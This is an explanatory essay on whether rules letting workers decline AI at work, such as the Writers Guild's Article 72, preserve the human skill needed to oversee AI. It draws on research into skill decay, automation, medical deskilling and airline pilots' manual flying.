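# Optional AI Use at Work and the Preservation of Human Skill

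## What an opt-in rule says and why it might protect skill

An asymmetric opt-in rule ("opt-in rule" for short) lets workers use artificial intelligence (AI) on the job but forbids employers from requiring it. Companies that hand work to AI still rely on people to notice and correct its mistakes, and people who don't do the work themselves may lose that ability or never gain it. One hope for opt-in rules is that if workers remain free to do the job themselves, enough of them will stay good at it to oversee the AI.

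A well-documented opt-in rule comes from the Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents American film and television writers. Hugh Reynolds recounts in *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* that the Guild struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract with a new article on generative AI. The Guild kept that article in its 2026 contract, which runs to May 1, 2030.

### The Writers Guild clause

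Article 72, set out in full in the WGA's 2023 memorandum of agreement, covers systems that learn patterns from data and produce content such as text, but not the older software behind visual effects. A writer who wants to use such a system needs the company's consent and must follow the company's policies. The company can refuse, for instance because machine-written text might weaken its copyright. But it may not require a writer, "as a condition of employment", to use a program that generates script material.

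A studio can therefore forbid a writer to use ChatGPT but cannot require the writer to use it. Nothing in the article would stop a studio from asking its whole staff to write without AI.

The rule has two limits that matter for skill. The ban on compulsion applies only to programs that write, so a studio may still require a writer to run a plagiarism checker. The larger gap is that a studio may give a writer an AI-produced script and instruct the writer to build on it, provided the studio discloses where the script came from. In the memorandum's example, a writer who rewrites an AI screenplay must receive at least the minimum fee for an original screenplay, plus the extra sum due when a company assigns no prior material, and the AI text does not count as source material when the Guild settles credit. These terms protect the writer's fee and credit, but a writer who never uses a chatbot could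 still spend a whole job repairing an AI draft, without the practice of starting from a blank page.

The 2026 contract keeps these rules and every other AI protection from 2023, according to the WGA's summary for members. In the 2026 memorandum, the parties amended one paragraph of Article 72, on twice-yearly meetings about AI, so that a company must now notify the Guild when it licenses scripts for training a commercial AI system.

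### What the Guild was bargaining for

The Guild's opening demand was closer to a ban than to an opt-in rule. It wanted to bar AI from writing or rewriting scripts or serving as source material, and to bar anyone from training AI on members' work. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings about technology, according to the WGA's status sheet of May 1, 2023. Three days later their bargaining body, the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), replied that writers wanted to use AI "without changing how credits are determined". Permission to use AI thus entered the talks as part of a dispute over credit. By August the studios were promising that writers "will not be disadvantaged" if AI wrote part of a script, as Good Morning America reported in *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios*.

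Much of the rest concerns pay. Writers feared that studios would generate first drafts with AI and hire people only to revise them, which Reynolds notes pays substantially less than original work. John Rogers, a board member of the Guild's western branch, said in LAist's *Writers Say AI Terms In WGA Deal Set Guardrails For The Industry* that the duty to disclose AI material was meant to keep studios from undermining writers' pay. He described the permission to use AI as openness to the future, and added that every writer he knew loathed the technology.

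Skill is missing from these accounts of the AI terms. The Guild pursued it elsewhere in the same negotiations, by asking for guaranteed time on the job and a training budget. Fortune (2023) reported that the Guild wanted some writers kept on staff throughout production so that they could gain experience beyond the writers' room. In 2026 it got the companies to raise their yearly payment for training showrunners, the writers who run a series, from $250,000 to $275,000. The parties bargained over Article 72 as a matter of credit, pay and control of the work. Any skill it preserves is a further benefit, which other people may hope for when they propose the same rule for other trades.

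### How the rule differs from its alternatives

Five arrangements are easy to confuse because, under most of them, some workers will use AI and others will not. They differ in who decides whether a worker uses AI and in what happens if the worker does nothing.

| Rule | May the worker use AI? | May the employer require it? | If the worker takes no step | Hollywood or general example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
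| Opt-in rule | Yes (in Hollywood, with the company's consent) | No | The worker works unaided | Article 72 |
| AI mandate | Yes | Yes | The worker falls short of the job's terms | An employer that writes AI use into targets or reviews |
| Ban | No | No | The worker works unaided | The Guild's opening demand, nearly |
| Opt-out right | Yes | Yes, until the worker objects | AI stays in the work | A tool that runs unless the worker refuses it |
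| No AI terms | As the employer decides | Yes, within the general law | The employer's choice stands | The studios' first counter-offer: meetings only |

An opt-in rule and an opt-out right both leave the final say with the worker, but only the opt-out right requires the worker to speak up to avoid AI use. For example, WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page of advice for members, tells writers to refuse if anyone at a pitch meeting asks to transcribe it with AI. The writer then has to object aloud to a possible buyer in the middle of a sale. A right that people must claim under those conditions will probably protect them less often than one that applies by default.

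The usage share, *u*, is the fraction of a worker's tasks done with AI, from 0 for none to 1 for all. A ban sets *u* at 0, and a mandate sets a minimum. A practice requirement makes people do a set amount of work, training or testing without AI. An opt-in rule lets workers choose *u*, so a workforce at 0.1 and a workforce at 1 both comply fully. Any effect the rule has on skill therefore depends on what workers choose.

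### Why oversight might depend on skill

The argument that people who supervise automated systems need practice is older than modern AI. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about process plants. She observed that designers may automate a plant because they think the operator is unreliable, but then leave the operator all the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

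Lost practice does its harm when an operator has to take over from an automated system. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen "may now be an inexperienced one". The expert also takes over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual actions, which require more skill than an ordinary day's work.

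Bainbridge thought the same held for knowledge. People more readily recall what they use often, and operators come to understand a plant only by acting on it and seeing what follows. Classroom teaching without practical exercises does not replace this experience. Former manual operators supervised the automated plants of her day, which were "riding on their skills", and she worried that their successors would not have those skills.

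Her account of watching suggests that skill does not guarantee oversight. Vigilance studies had found that even a motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, no amount of practice will let the person check its decisions in real time. The person can judge only whether they look acceptable.

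The paper is an argument supported by some studies, and Bainbridge states as a known fact, without measuring it, that manual skill fades. Part of her case also depends on time pressure. The crew of an aircraft in trouble has little time to think, but a programmer reading AI-written code can usually stop for an hour, and Bainbridge concluded that people free of time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Her point that people learn by doing and keep the knowledge they use applies best to desk work.

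Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Evidently some workers will choose to work unaided when nobody stops them, though this is a single anecdote. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible, rather than relying on workers' preferences. She also saw that the need for practice grows as the machines improve. The most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest spending on human training.

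### Deskilling, never-skilling and oversight competence

Current writing, most of it about medicine, uses separate terms for Bainbridge's ageing expert and her unpractised successor. *Deskilling* is the decay of trained people's skill because a machine does the work that kept them in practice. Grover, a physician, gives an example from colonoscopy, the inspection of the bowel by camera. After AI was introduced to help spot suspicious growths, experienced doctors' detection rate in procedures without AI fell from about 28% to 22%. This is a before-and-after comparison, so something besides the AI may also have changed.

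*Never-skilling* occurs when newcomers fail to acquire a skill because a machine did the work they would have learned from. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) illustrates it with chest pain. Of about 42.6 million American emergency visits for chest pain, only 5.1% ended in a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks, and more than half had causes outside the heart. A doctor seeing such a patient has to consider many possible causes and make a first list of them. If AI always supplies that list, the trainee learns to compare and approve lists but gets no practice making one. The harm is hard to see because the trainee has no earlier, better performance to measure against.

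Medical writers also warn of *mis-skilling*, in which people learn a machine's mistakes as if they were good practice. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026), this can happen at any stage of a career.

*Oversight competence* is the ability to notice that an AI's output is wrong, work out why, and correct it or take over. The later steps depend on noticing the error, and *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers that a language model gave to clinical scenarios.

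This ability may depend on being able to do the work oneself, and *AI In Dental Education* offers a plausible mechanism. It defines critical appraisal as judging an AI output against clinical evidence, professional guidelines and the clinician's own independent reasoning. Someone who has never reasoned through such a case alone has only the evidence and the guidelines to go on. Similarly, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guideline for sonographers (the specialists who perform ultrasound scans), warns that trainees who learn anatomy and measurement only with AI may never gain the unaided competence they need to recognise its errors. It also acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in sonographers, and that the worry comes from studies of other kinds of imaging and from theory.

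### The argument in five premises

The case for an opt-in rule as a protector of skill has several steps, and its supporters can easily slide from one to the next without noticing. Written out, it needs these premises:

1. Regular unaided work keeps a skill that would otherwise fade.
2. Newcomers given the choice will still build the skill.
3. Workers allowed to decline AI can afford to.
4. Enough of them will decline, often enough and on the right tasks.
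5. The skill kept is the skill that catches AI errors.

If all five hold, then a rule that only forbids compulsion will keep alive the expertise that overseeing AI requires. They have to hold together, which is a demanding condition. Someone who gave each premise four chances in five, and treated them as independent, would end up giving the whole argument about one chance in three. (They are probably not independent. A trade whose members can easily afford to decline AI may also be one where more of them do.)

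The first premise is about human learning, and it contains a quantity. Suppose a worker keeps a skill by doing at least a share *m* of the relevant tasks unaided. Since a worker with usage share *u* does 1 − *u* of them unaided, the skill survives as long as

1 − *u* ≥ *m*.

If *m* is small, say one task in twenty, an opt-in rule could succeed even among people who like AI and use it nearly all day. If *m* is a half, they would have to decline it for half their tasks. A team's average *u* is misleading because an average of 0.5 may describe a team whose members all split their work evenly, or one in which half never use AI and half always do. The two teams will have very different skills in ten years.

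The value of *u* also doesn't show which tasks a worker does without AI. Someone who writes the routine passages alone and gives AI the hard ones is practising what least needs practice, which is why premise 4 includes the words "on the right tasks". How a worker uses AI matters too. The researcher Turner told JMIR, a medical journal, that skills decline when AI substitutes for mental effort, and that there are "sparks of potential upskilling" when it demands effort. One worker could therefore be losing skill while another with the same *u* is gaining it.

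The argument needs a separate premise for newcomers because they have to decide whether to use AI before they can tell what they would lose by it. Unlike a senior doctor, a trainee who lets AI draft the list of diagnoses does not know what making one involves. If premise 2 failed and the others held, an opt-in rule would still work for a while because people who had learned their trade before AI arrived would still have their skills. The rule's failure would show only as they retired, which is Bainbridge's worry about later generations.

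Premise 3 concerns whether workers can decline AI, and premise 4 concerns whether they want to. Article 72 forbids studios to make AI use a condition of employment, but it doesn't set deadlines that a writer working without AI could meet, and a right to decline is worth little to someone who loses work by exercising it. Even workers who could decline without losing work may not want to. Rogers's remark that every writer he knew loathed AI suggests that Hollywood writers would have declined it freely in 2023, but he was one board member giving his impression of a craft whose members had just spent months on strike, partly over AI. In a trade where people enjoy using AI, the same clause could leave very little work done without it.

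The last premise assumes that doing a job well and catching a machine's errors at that job draw on the same ability. Bainbridge's account of the overtaxed human monitor gives reason to doubt this. Grover expects some never-skilling to be unavoidable, because insisting on manual work is inefficient where a safe automated tool exists. He proposes that medicine decide which skills to let go, which to maintain at a baseline for safety, and which new skills of overseeing AI to teach alongside them. If overseeing AI is largely a separate skill, years of unaided work would be a slow and expensive way to learn it.

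## How skills fade and how much practice keeps them

Decades of research support the premise that regular unaided work preserves a skill. Armed forces paid for much of this research, and much of the more recent work was done in hospitals. A soldier or a doctor may learn a procedure and then not need it for a year, so someone has to decide when to retrain them. In most of the experiments, researchers train people on a task, measure their performance at the end of training, keep them away from the task for a while and test them again. Psychologists call the time away the *retention interval* and the loss *skill decay*.

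### Weeks and months without practice

In 1998 Arthur, Bennett, Stanush and McNelly pooled such experiments from 53 articles in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They measured loss in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another. Someone who was average at the end of training and then loses one standard deviation falls to about the 16th percentile of the trained group. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, a doctoral thesis, reproduces their results:

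| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | None |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | 1.27 |

(Elsewhere the thesis gives the loss beyond a year as 1.40.)

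The losses don't rise steadily with the length of the gap. People are unlikely to forget more of a skill in ten days than in two months, so the rows must differ in tasks as well as intervals. Half the results come from gaps of a week or less, and several studies had people memorise nonsense syllables. When Tatel repeated the analysis with only tasks that have a physical component, the loss of accuracy within a week shrank to 0.13. The longest gaps are the most relevant to someone who hands work to AI for years, but only three results cover more than a year.

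Tatel then pooled a much larger set, 1,352 results from 457 sources, again for skills with a physical component. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations for each month of disuse and speed by about 0.06. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that people lose half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. The length of disuse explained only about 14% of the variation between the accuracy results, so these averages cover skills that fade at very different rates. They also exclude purely mental work, such as judging whether an argument holds.

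### Depth of learning and speed of recovery

How well people learned a skill matters about as much as how long they have gone without practicing it. Gardlin and Sitterley (1972), in *Degradation of Learned Skills*, a review for NASA, found that in every study of the question, people who trained more performed better after a break.

A 1963 experiment by Hammerton shows how much extra practice can help people keep a skill. Eighteen of Hammerton's colleagues learned to steer a spot of light onto a line with a thumb joystick. They took about 46 seconds at first and about 10 seconds after training. Half of them stopped there, while the others practised until their times met a stricter test of steadiness. On the first test after 26 weeks without practice, those who had stopped earlier took about 40 seconds and those who had practised longer took about 19.

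On that first test, the people with less training looked almost like beginners. Yet Hammerton's volunteers had kept much of their skill, and they needed only about half as much time to regain their old standard as they had needed to reach it. In other studies, people typically got back to their final training level in fewer than half the original number of trials, and in one experiment they recovered up to three quarters of the loss in five minutes. Researchers at Parks College, an aeronautical school in Illinois, tested 70 pilots who had held their licences for six months to nine years. Private pilots whose instrument flying had slipped needed an average of two and a half hours of flight instruction and 50 minutes of ground instruction to regain it.

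Fast recovery helps an organisation whose AI might be unavailable for a month, because its staff would struggle at first and then improve. It helps much less when the AI makes one mistake among hundreds of correct answers. The reviewer has to catch that mistake at first sight, and a reviewer who misses it has no reason to practise.

Learning a skill thoroughly may also only delay its loss. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on skill retention, describes an experiment in which students practised keeping a pointer on a moving target for either one hour or eight. After two years without practice, the two groups did equally well. But eight hours in a laboratory is very different from twenty years in a profession, so the result is weak evidence of how long a veteran's skill would last.

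### Physical and mental skills

In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published the classic experiment on which parts of a skill fade first. They taught people to fly by instruments in a ground simulator, stopped all practice for four months and then tested them again. The trainees could still scan the instruments and work the controls fairly well, but they had lost much more of the mental side of flying, such as recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which steps they had done and picturing where the aircraft was.

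Gawron describes a 1960 report of what appears to be the same experiment. One group had five training trials and the other ten, and the group with ten did better throughout. Emergency procedures, which Bainbridge's operators would need when they took over, were among the skills that declined most. A later simulation of a spacecraft's flight into orbit gave similar results. Without practice, people's control of the vehicle declined only moderately during the first three months, but their performance of the procedures had declined sharply after one month.

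A meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues found an average skill loss of 1.15 standard deviations on mental tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. Wang's 2010 dissertation, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, also a meta-analysis, likewise found more decay on tasks with greater mental demands.

Older machines such as power tools took over physical work, but an AI system that drafts a diagnosis or writes a program takes over recalling and reasoning. These seem to be the skills people lose fastest, which is the main reason to expect AI to erode more skill than older machines did.

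However, Wang found only modest decay on complex tasks, and Tatel found that people generally kept complex skills better than simple ones. Professional work is usually both mental and complex, so the faster decay of mental skills and the better retention of complex ones lead to opposite predictions. Gardlin and Sitterley suggest a way to reconcile the findings. They argue that procedures and continuous control are not distinct kinds of task and differ largely in how they are organised. A list of switches to press in an arbitrary order has little structure to aid memory. A doctor's reasoning from symptoms to causes has much more, so it may last longer than the flight procedures did. The laboratory evidence makes faster decay of mental skills plausible for AI users, but it doesn't give a rate for any profession.

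### Producing an answer and reading one

People also tend to remember material better if they produced it themselves than if they read it, which psychologists call the *generation effect*. The closely related *testing effect* is that recalling something strengthens memory more than studying it again. In a 2006 study by Roediger and Karpicke, students who reread a prose passage did better on a test a few minutes later, but those who had practised recalling it did better after a delay of days. A common explanation is that recall practises the memory search a person will need later, while rereading lets them skip it.

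A worker who reads an AI's answer before attempting the problem is like the students who reread, and so is a trainee doctor whose first list of diagnoses always comes from AI.

In a 1969 army experiment by Grimsley, summarised by Gardlin and Sitterley, trainees learned a 92-step procedure on the control panel of a missile system. Those who returned at four weeks and again at six weeks averaged 85.3 correct responses at six weeks, while those who returned only at six weeks averaged 75.8. This gives some idea of how much one earlier attempt helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of being tested, because the trainees who returned at four weeks also had a refresher before their test.

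The same experiment also suggests that watching has some value. Trainees who prepared for a test from written instructions alone did worse than those who also practised on a full-size drawing of the panel, and worse than those who watched a demonstration. An AI that works through a problem step by step while the user follows closely may therefore preserve more skill than one that only gives the result.

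The timing of practice also matters. People remember more facts and vocabulary if they spread the same amount of study over several days (the *spacing effect*). Gardlin and Sitterley found conflicting results for physical skills, and judged that spacing mattered much less than the amount of training. There is a little evidence about practice after training. In a 1965 study they describe, students learned to match colours to the slots of a control stick. Weekly rehearsal over six weeks preserved their performance better than a single warm-up after two weeks without practice. If that holds more generally, a worker who does one case unaided each week would keep more skill than one who does all the year's unaided cases in December.

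### Total and partial disuse

Nearly all of these experiments studied people who had stopped doing the task altogether. An opt-in rule is more likely to reduce practice than to end it. Some workers will occasionally do whole tasks unaided, and others will do part of every task and leave the rest to AI.

Occasional practice of the whole task seems to help a good deal. In Tatel's analysis, people who had some chance to perform during the gap lost about 0.06 standard deviations less accuracy a month, a large difference given that the average loss was 0.08. But only a tenth of the accuracy results came from studies that reported such chances, which ranged from an earlier test to the use of a simulator. Tatel found no clear benefit for speed.

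Occasional practice may leave people well short of those who do the work every day. In 1967 Caines and Danoff compared military pilots with regular flying duties to pilots who flew only to maintain their proficiency. According to Gawron, the second group had more deficiencies, from takeoff to landing, and those who had flown this reduced schedule for two years or more were worse than those who had not. The second group was weakest at tasks that required taking in a lot of information quickly while handling the aircraft. The pilots were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

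People can evidently do a job regularly and still be out of practice at its hardest parts. Hollister and colleagues graded private and commercial pilots on three test flights in 1973. The pilots scored highest on preflight checks and takeoff, which are part of every flight, and lowest on skills they seldom practised, such as stalls and flying by instruments. The next section describes simulator studies of airline crews that found a similar split between manual control and the mental work that cockpit computers had taken over.

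### Losing a skill without noticing

Partial disuse may also be harder to notice than total disuse. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, point out that someone who has stopped doing a task knows it, and may suspect that they are rusty. A surgeon who keeps operating successfully with an AI assistant has little reason to wonder whether they could still choose the right technique or navigate difficult anatomy alone.

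*A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction*, a theoretical paper, predicts that trainees with a good AI assistant will improve quickly and outperform trainees without one, but only while they have the assistant. It uses the term "autopilot performance" for good work with AI that hides weak learning.

The paper by Macnamara and colleagues reports no experiment of its own. Researchers have tested its claims that disused skills decline, that mental demands make the decline worse, and that people sometimes follow faulty automation. The paper also claims that AI causes more decay than older automation, that experts fail to notice the decay, and that AI can hold learners back, but these were conjectures when it appeared. In 2024, Macnamara and colleagues knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skill.

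The fall in colonoscopy doctors' unaided detection rates, described earlier, is more recent evidence on the first conjecture. It is consistent with decay, but it doesn't compare AI with older automation and can't show whether the doctors had noticed the fall. The 1973 flight tests offer an indirect hint about awareness. According to Gawron, the pilots' assessments of their own skill were unrelated to how well they flew. People can therefore misjudge a skill like this without AI, but it remains unknown whether AI makes them worse at judging it.

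The argument for faster decay also assumes that users stop thinking when the AI gives an answer. Macnamara and colleagues reason that an assistant built to do more of the thinking leaves the user fewer chances to think. But a radiologist who reads each scan and writes down a conclusion before looking at what the AI found has a usage share of 1 and still practises on every case.

### How little practice is enough

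The argument for an opt-in rule needs a value for *m*, the minimum share of unaided tasks, and research gives some idea of what *m* depends on. People with more initial training need less practice to keep their skills. In one series of experiments that Gawron reviews, rehearsal helped people who had trained for a few days but made no difference to those who had trained for ten days. Newcomers would then need a larger share of unaided tasks than veterans. Gardlin and Sitterley also found that practice during a break helps procedures more than physical control, which is mildly encouraging because people forget procedures sooner.

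American regulators let a private pilot fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying, but a pilot who wants to fly by instruments can be inactive for only six months. The shorter limit fits what Mengelkoch and colleagues found about mental skills, though no experiment shows that six months is when pilots become unsafe.

Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, tries to calculate how often pilots should practise. He assumes that skill falls by a constant proportion in each period, so that after *t* months without practice

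*R*(*t*) = *R*(0) · e^(−λ*t*),

where *R*(0) is the starting level and λ is the rate of forgetting. He takes 80% of the starting level as the lowest acceptable skill, and a loss of 30% in four months as the rate for mental skills. These figures make λ about 0.09 a month, and skill reaches the 80% floor after about two and a half months. The method is reasonable, but the 30% is not. Leonidov attributes it to a simulator study of working airline pilots, none of whom had taken a four-month break. The formula can turn a known rate of decay into a practice schedule, but for most jobs nobody has measured the rate.

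Estimating *m* would require varying the share of real work that people do unaided and measuring how much skill they keep, and none of these studies did that. Even within one profession, *m* may not have a single value, because the experiments suggest that skill loss depends on the time between attempts, and the same share of unaided work can mean very different gaps. If two workers each use AI for 95% of their tasks, one who handles 40 cases a day still does two unaided every day, while one who handles two a month does one unaided about every ten months. That is well beyond the six and a half months in which people lose half of their trained accuracy on physical tasks.

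## Airline pilots, for whom manual practice is mostly optional

For decades, airline pilots have had roughly the choice that an opt-in rule would give other workers. At many airlines, pilots may switch off the automation and fly by hand when conditions are good, but no one requires them to do so for more than a few minutes of an ordinary flight. Researchers have asked pilots how often they choose to fly by hand and have tested their skills in simulators. The results bear most directly on the fourth premise, that enough workers will choose unaided work, often enough and on the right tasks.

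Pilots can switch off some kinds of automation and keep others. The *autopilot* moves the controls, and the *autothrottle* sets the engine power. The *flight director* displays the control movements needed to stay on the planned path. The *flight management computer* stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and works out what comes next. Pilots fly on *raw data* when they do without the flight director and rely on the basic instruments. A pilot who turns off only the autopilot flies by hand but still follows the flight director's instructions, like a programmer who types out code written by an AI.

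### How much choice pilots have

The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, surveyed 5,650 pilots for *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills* (2020). About 36% of those who answered a question on policy said their airline allowed and supported manual flying without limits. Many others could fly by hand only in good visibility, in light traffic or below a certain altitude. Pilots in Europe and North America had the most freedom, with more than half reporting no limits, compared with 13% in the Middle East and North Africa. Only 4% of respondents worked in North America, so the overall figures may not represent pilots worldwide.

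Some airlines come close to requiring automation. Some pilots told IATA that their employers forbid them to turn off the autothrottle, fly an approach on raw data or fly by hand above 10,000 feet. When IATA asked pilots to pick statements that matched their airline's policy, 1,238 of 4,044 chose one that called for turning the autopilot on as soon as possible after takeoff and off as late as possible before landing.

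American investigators linked a policy of this kind to a crash. In July 2013 Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, came in too low and too slow at San Francisco and hit a seawall short of the runway, killing three passengers. The investigators listed poor manual proficiency among the contributing factors, according to RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from a safety group for the Americas. The investigators also noted that Asiana's policy emphasised full use of automation, and recommended that the airline allow more manual flying in training and in service. RASG-PA cautions that a single extreme event may not reflect a general pattern.

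Even when an airline lets pilots decide whether to fly manually, their choice differs from that of a worker under an opt-in rule. An airliner's automation is normally on and the pilot has to turn it off, which is closer to a right to opt out. If people tend to keep the default, a worker under an opt-in rule will do more unaided work than a pilot does, at least until using AI becomes a habit. Pilots also have no choice for most of a long flight, because crews must use the autopilot at the cruising altitudes where aircraft fly with reduced vertical spacing. And a pilot who practises manual flying does so with passengers aboard and adds to the other pilot's workload.

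Compulsory training, however, gives pilots an advantage over most people who use AI. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, requires airlines to train pilots in manual flying. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) lists the required exercises, which include hand-flown departures and arrivals, recovery from a stall and an approach with a failed engine. Because pilots' skills depend partly on this required practice, an opt-in rule without such training might preserve less skill than aviation has.

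### What pilots practised and what they lost

In 2014, Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist, and three colleagues published the most detailed test. They recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from U.S. airlines, seven captains and nine first officers. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, about three quarters of that time in aircraft with a flight management computer. Each flew simulator sessions around Memphis, an airport where most had never flown. Another 747 pilot sat in the second seat and did the tasks they delegated, but gave no hints or warnings.

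Beforehand, 11 of the 16 pilots said that they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on to keep their skills sharp. Only two did so with all of these aids off. None practised conventional navigation, which involves tuning in to radio beacons and following a chart, although all had trained in it extensively when they learned to fly. Most of these pilots therefore practised steering voluntarily but left the mental work to the computers.

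The pilots followed a programmed route with full automation, by hand with the flight director, and by hand on raw data. On raw data, they went off course in one of 48 assignments during the arrival and kept to every assigned altitude during the approach. They had more trouble controlling speed, especially in the missed approach, the busy climb after an abandoned landing. During the arrival and approach, neither the level of automation nor a pilot's recent practice made a statistically significant difference. Casner and colleagues described the pilots' control skills as somewhat rusty but largely intact.

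Navigation went much worse. When the pilots had to fly an arrival, an approach and a missed approach without the flight management computer, only one of the 16 made no errors. Seven misjudged the missed approach point, where a crew that cannot see the runway must give up the landing. Four of them had failed to set the final course printed on their chart, and passed at least two nautical miles to one side of it. The other three announced the point at least three miles too early or too late. Six pilots then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach. Four pilots missed descents to altitudes they had read on the chart and said aloud.

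All but one of the pilots could still tune the beacon, and all but one could fly to it without difficulty, so they still knew how to use the equipment. They had trouble keeping track of where they were and what they had to do next, which the computer normally does for them. Mengelkoch and colleagues had found the same difference between control and mental skills in people who had stopped flying for four months. The 747 pilots, by contrast, had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year.

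The last test most resembles overseeing AI. Without telling the pilots, the researchers disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults. In two, the pilot's own altimeter or heading indicator was wrong while the other ones in the cockpit were right. In the third, every airspeed reading was wrong.

| Faulty reading | Pilots who remarked on a problem | Who checked other instruments | Who identified the fault | Who strayed from the assigned altitude or heading, or came near a stall |
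|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Heading | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Airspeed | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The pilots noticed nearly every fault but were much less reliable at responding to them. All five who failed to check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. With the airspeed fault, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. After the first warning, 14 lowered the nose but only five added power. Nearly all the pilots identified this fault at some point, but nearly all still came close to a stall, so identifying a fault did not ensure that they handled it well.

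Seven pilots said their airline's training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings. They did no better than the other nine on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar failures. If so, rehearsing an AI system's known mistakes may do little to prepare people for new ones. But a comparison of so few pilots could easily miss a moderate benefit from the training.

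The researchers also asked pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the task, the flight in general or something unrelated. Pilots were thinking about something unrelated 20% of the time with full automation and 7% of the time when they flew by hand on raw data. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (0.76), but they controlled the aircraft no less accurately.

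Casner and colleagues infer that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow along while the computer navigates, and lose them if they let their minds drift. If so, AI users could stay in practice by thinking along with the AI. But a simpler explanation may be that inattentive people make more mistakes on the day of a test, whatever their habits at work. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation between mind-wandering and navigation errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The researchers also had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they inferred a decline from poor performance and the pilots' accounts of their training.

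### Practice that comes with the roster

A larger study found that control skills can fade too. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets fly a precision approach by hand on raw data in a simulator. The long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path, and recent practice was a better predictor of precision than total flying hours or time since flight school. *Stirring the Pot*, another paper by the same researchers, also linked fine control to recent practice, especially in long-haul fleets.

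Casner and colleagues counted an error only when a pilot was off by more than 10 knots or 300 feet, or when the course indicator had swung as far as it could go. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots deviated on average. The two sets of results are compatible because a pilot could become much less precise and still stay within Casner's limits.

The short-haul pilots made 16 or 17 landings a month and the long-haul pilots two or three. The two groups also flew different aircraft, the Airbus A320 and the larger A340, which may explain some of the gap. But an earlier study by Ebbatson also found that flying in the few weeks before a test mattered more than total career hours.

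Pilots in the short-haul group got extra practice because their rosters included more landings, so they did not have to choose to do it or find the energy for it at the end of a shift. The study therefore supports the premise that regular unaided work keeps a skill, but provides little evidence about whether people will choose to do that work. To help long-haul crews, Haslbeck and Hoermann recommended better training or changes to the work itself, such as moving pilots between long-haul and short-haul flying more often.

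These results are hard to turn into a figure for *m*, the minimum share of tasks a worker must do unaided, because the share depends on which task is measured. RASG-PA reports that, in flight data from three large airlines, pilots flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average. Measured by time, five minutes gives a usage share of about 0.92 on a one-hour flight and 0.99 on a ten-hour flight, which would suggest that a very small *m* is enough for basic control. However, those few minutes usually include the takeoff and the landing. Most pilots do nearly all of the landing by hand, while the 747 pilots did no navigating without a computer.

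### Pilots' confidence in their practice

Most pilots in one study believed that they practised enough. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) tested 30 pilots from American airlines who had spent an average of about seven years in their current aircraft and seat. They flew five basic manoeuvres in a simulator on raw data, without an autothrottle, a map display or a prior briefing on each manoeuvre. A check pilot graded them from 1 to 5, where 4 meant the standard for an American airline transport pilot certificate and 3 meant small deviations that the pilot promptly corrected.

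The average grade was below 4 on every manoeuvre. Pilots averaged 3.2 on the takeoff, their best manoeuvre, and less than 2.4 on holding, their worst. In holding, an aircraft circles in a set pattern while it waits, which the pilots rarely if ever did on raw data in their jobs.

Yet 79% of the pilots agreed at least somewhat that they often practised basic instrument skills, and 80% strongly agreed that they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Every pilot expressed at least some confidence in flying a takeoff with an engine failure, an instrument approach and a missed approach on raw data, though 79% agreed that their basic instrument skills had slipped over time. Their answers did not correlate with their grades, and Gillen concluded that they had a false sense of confidence.

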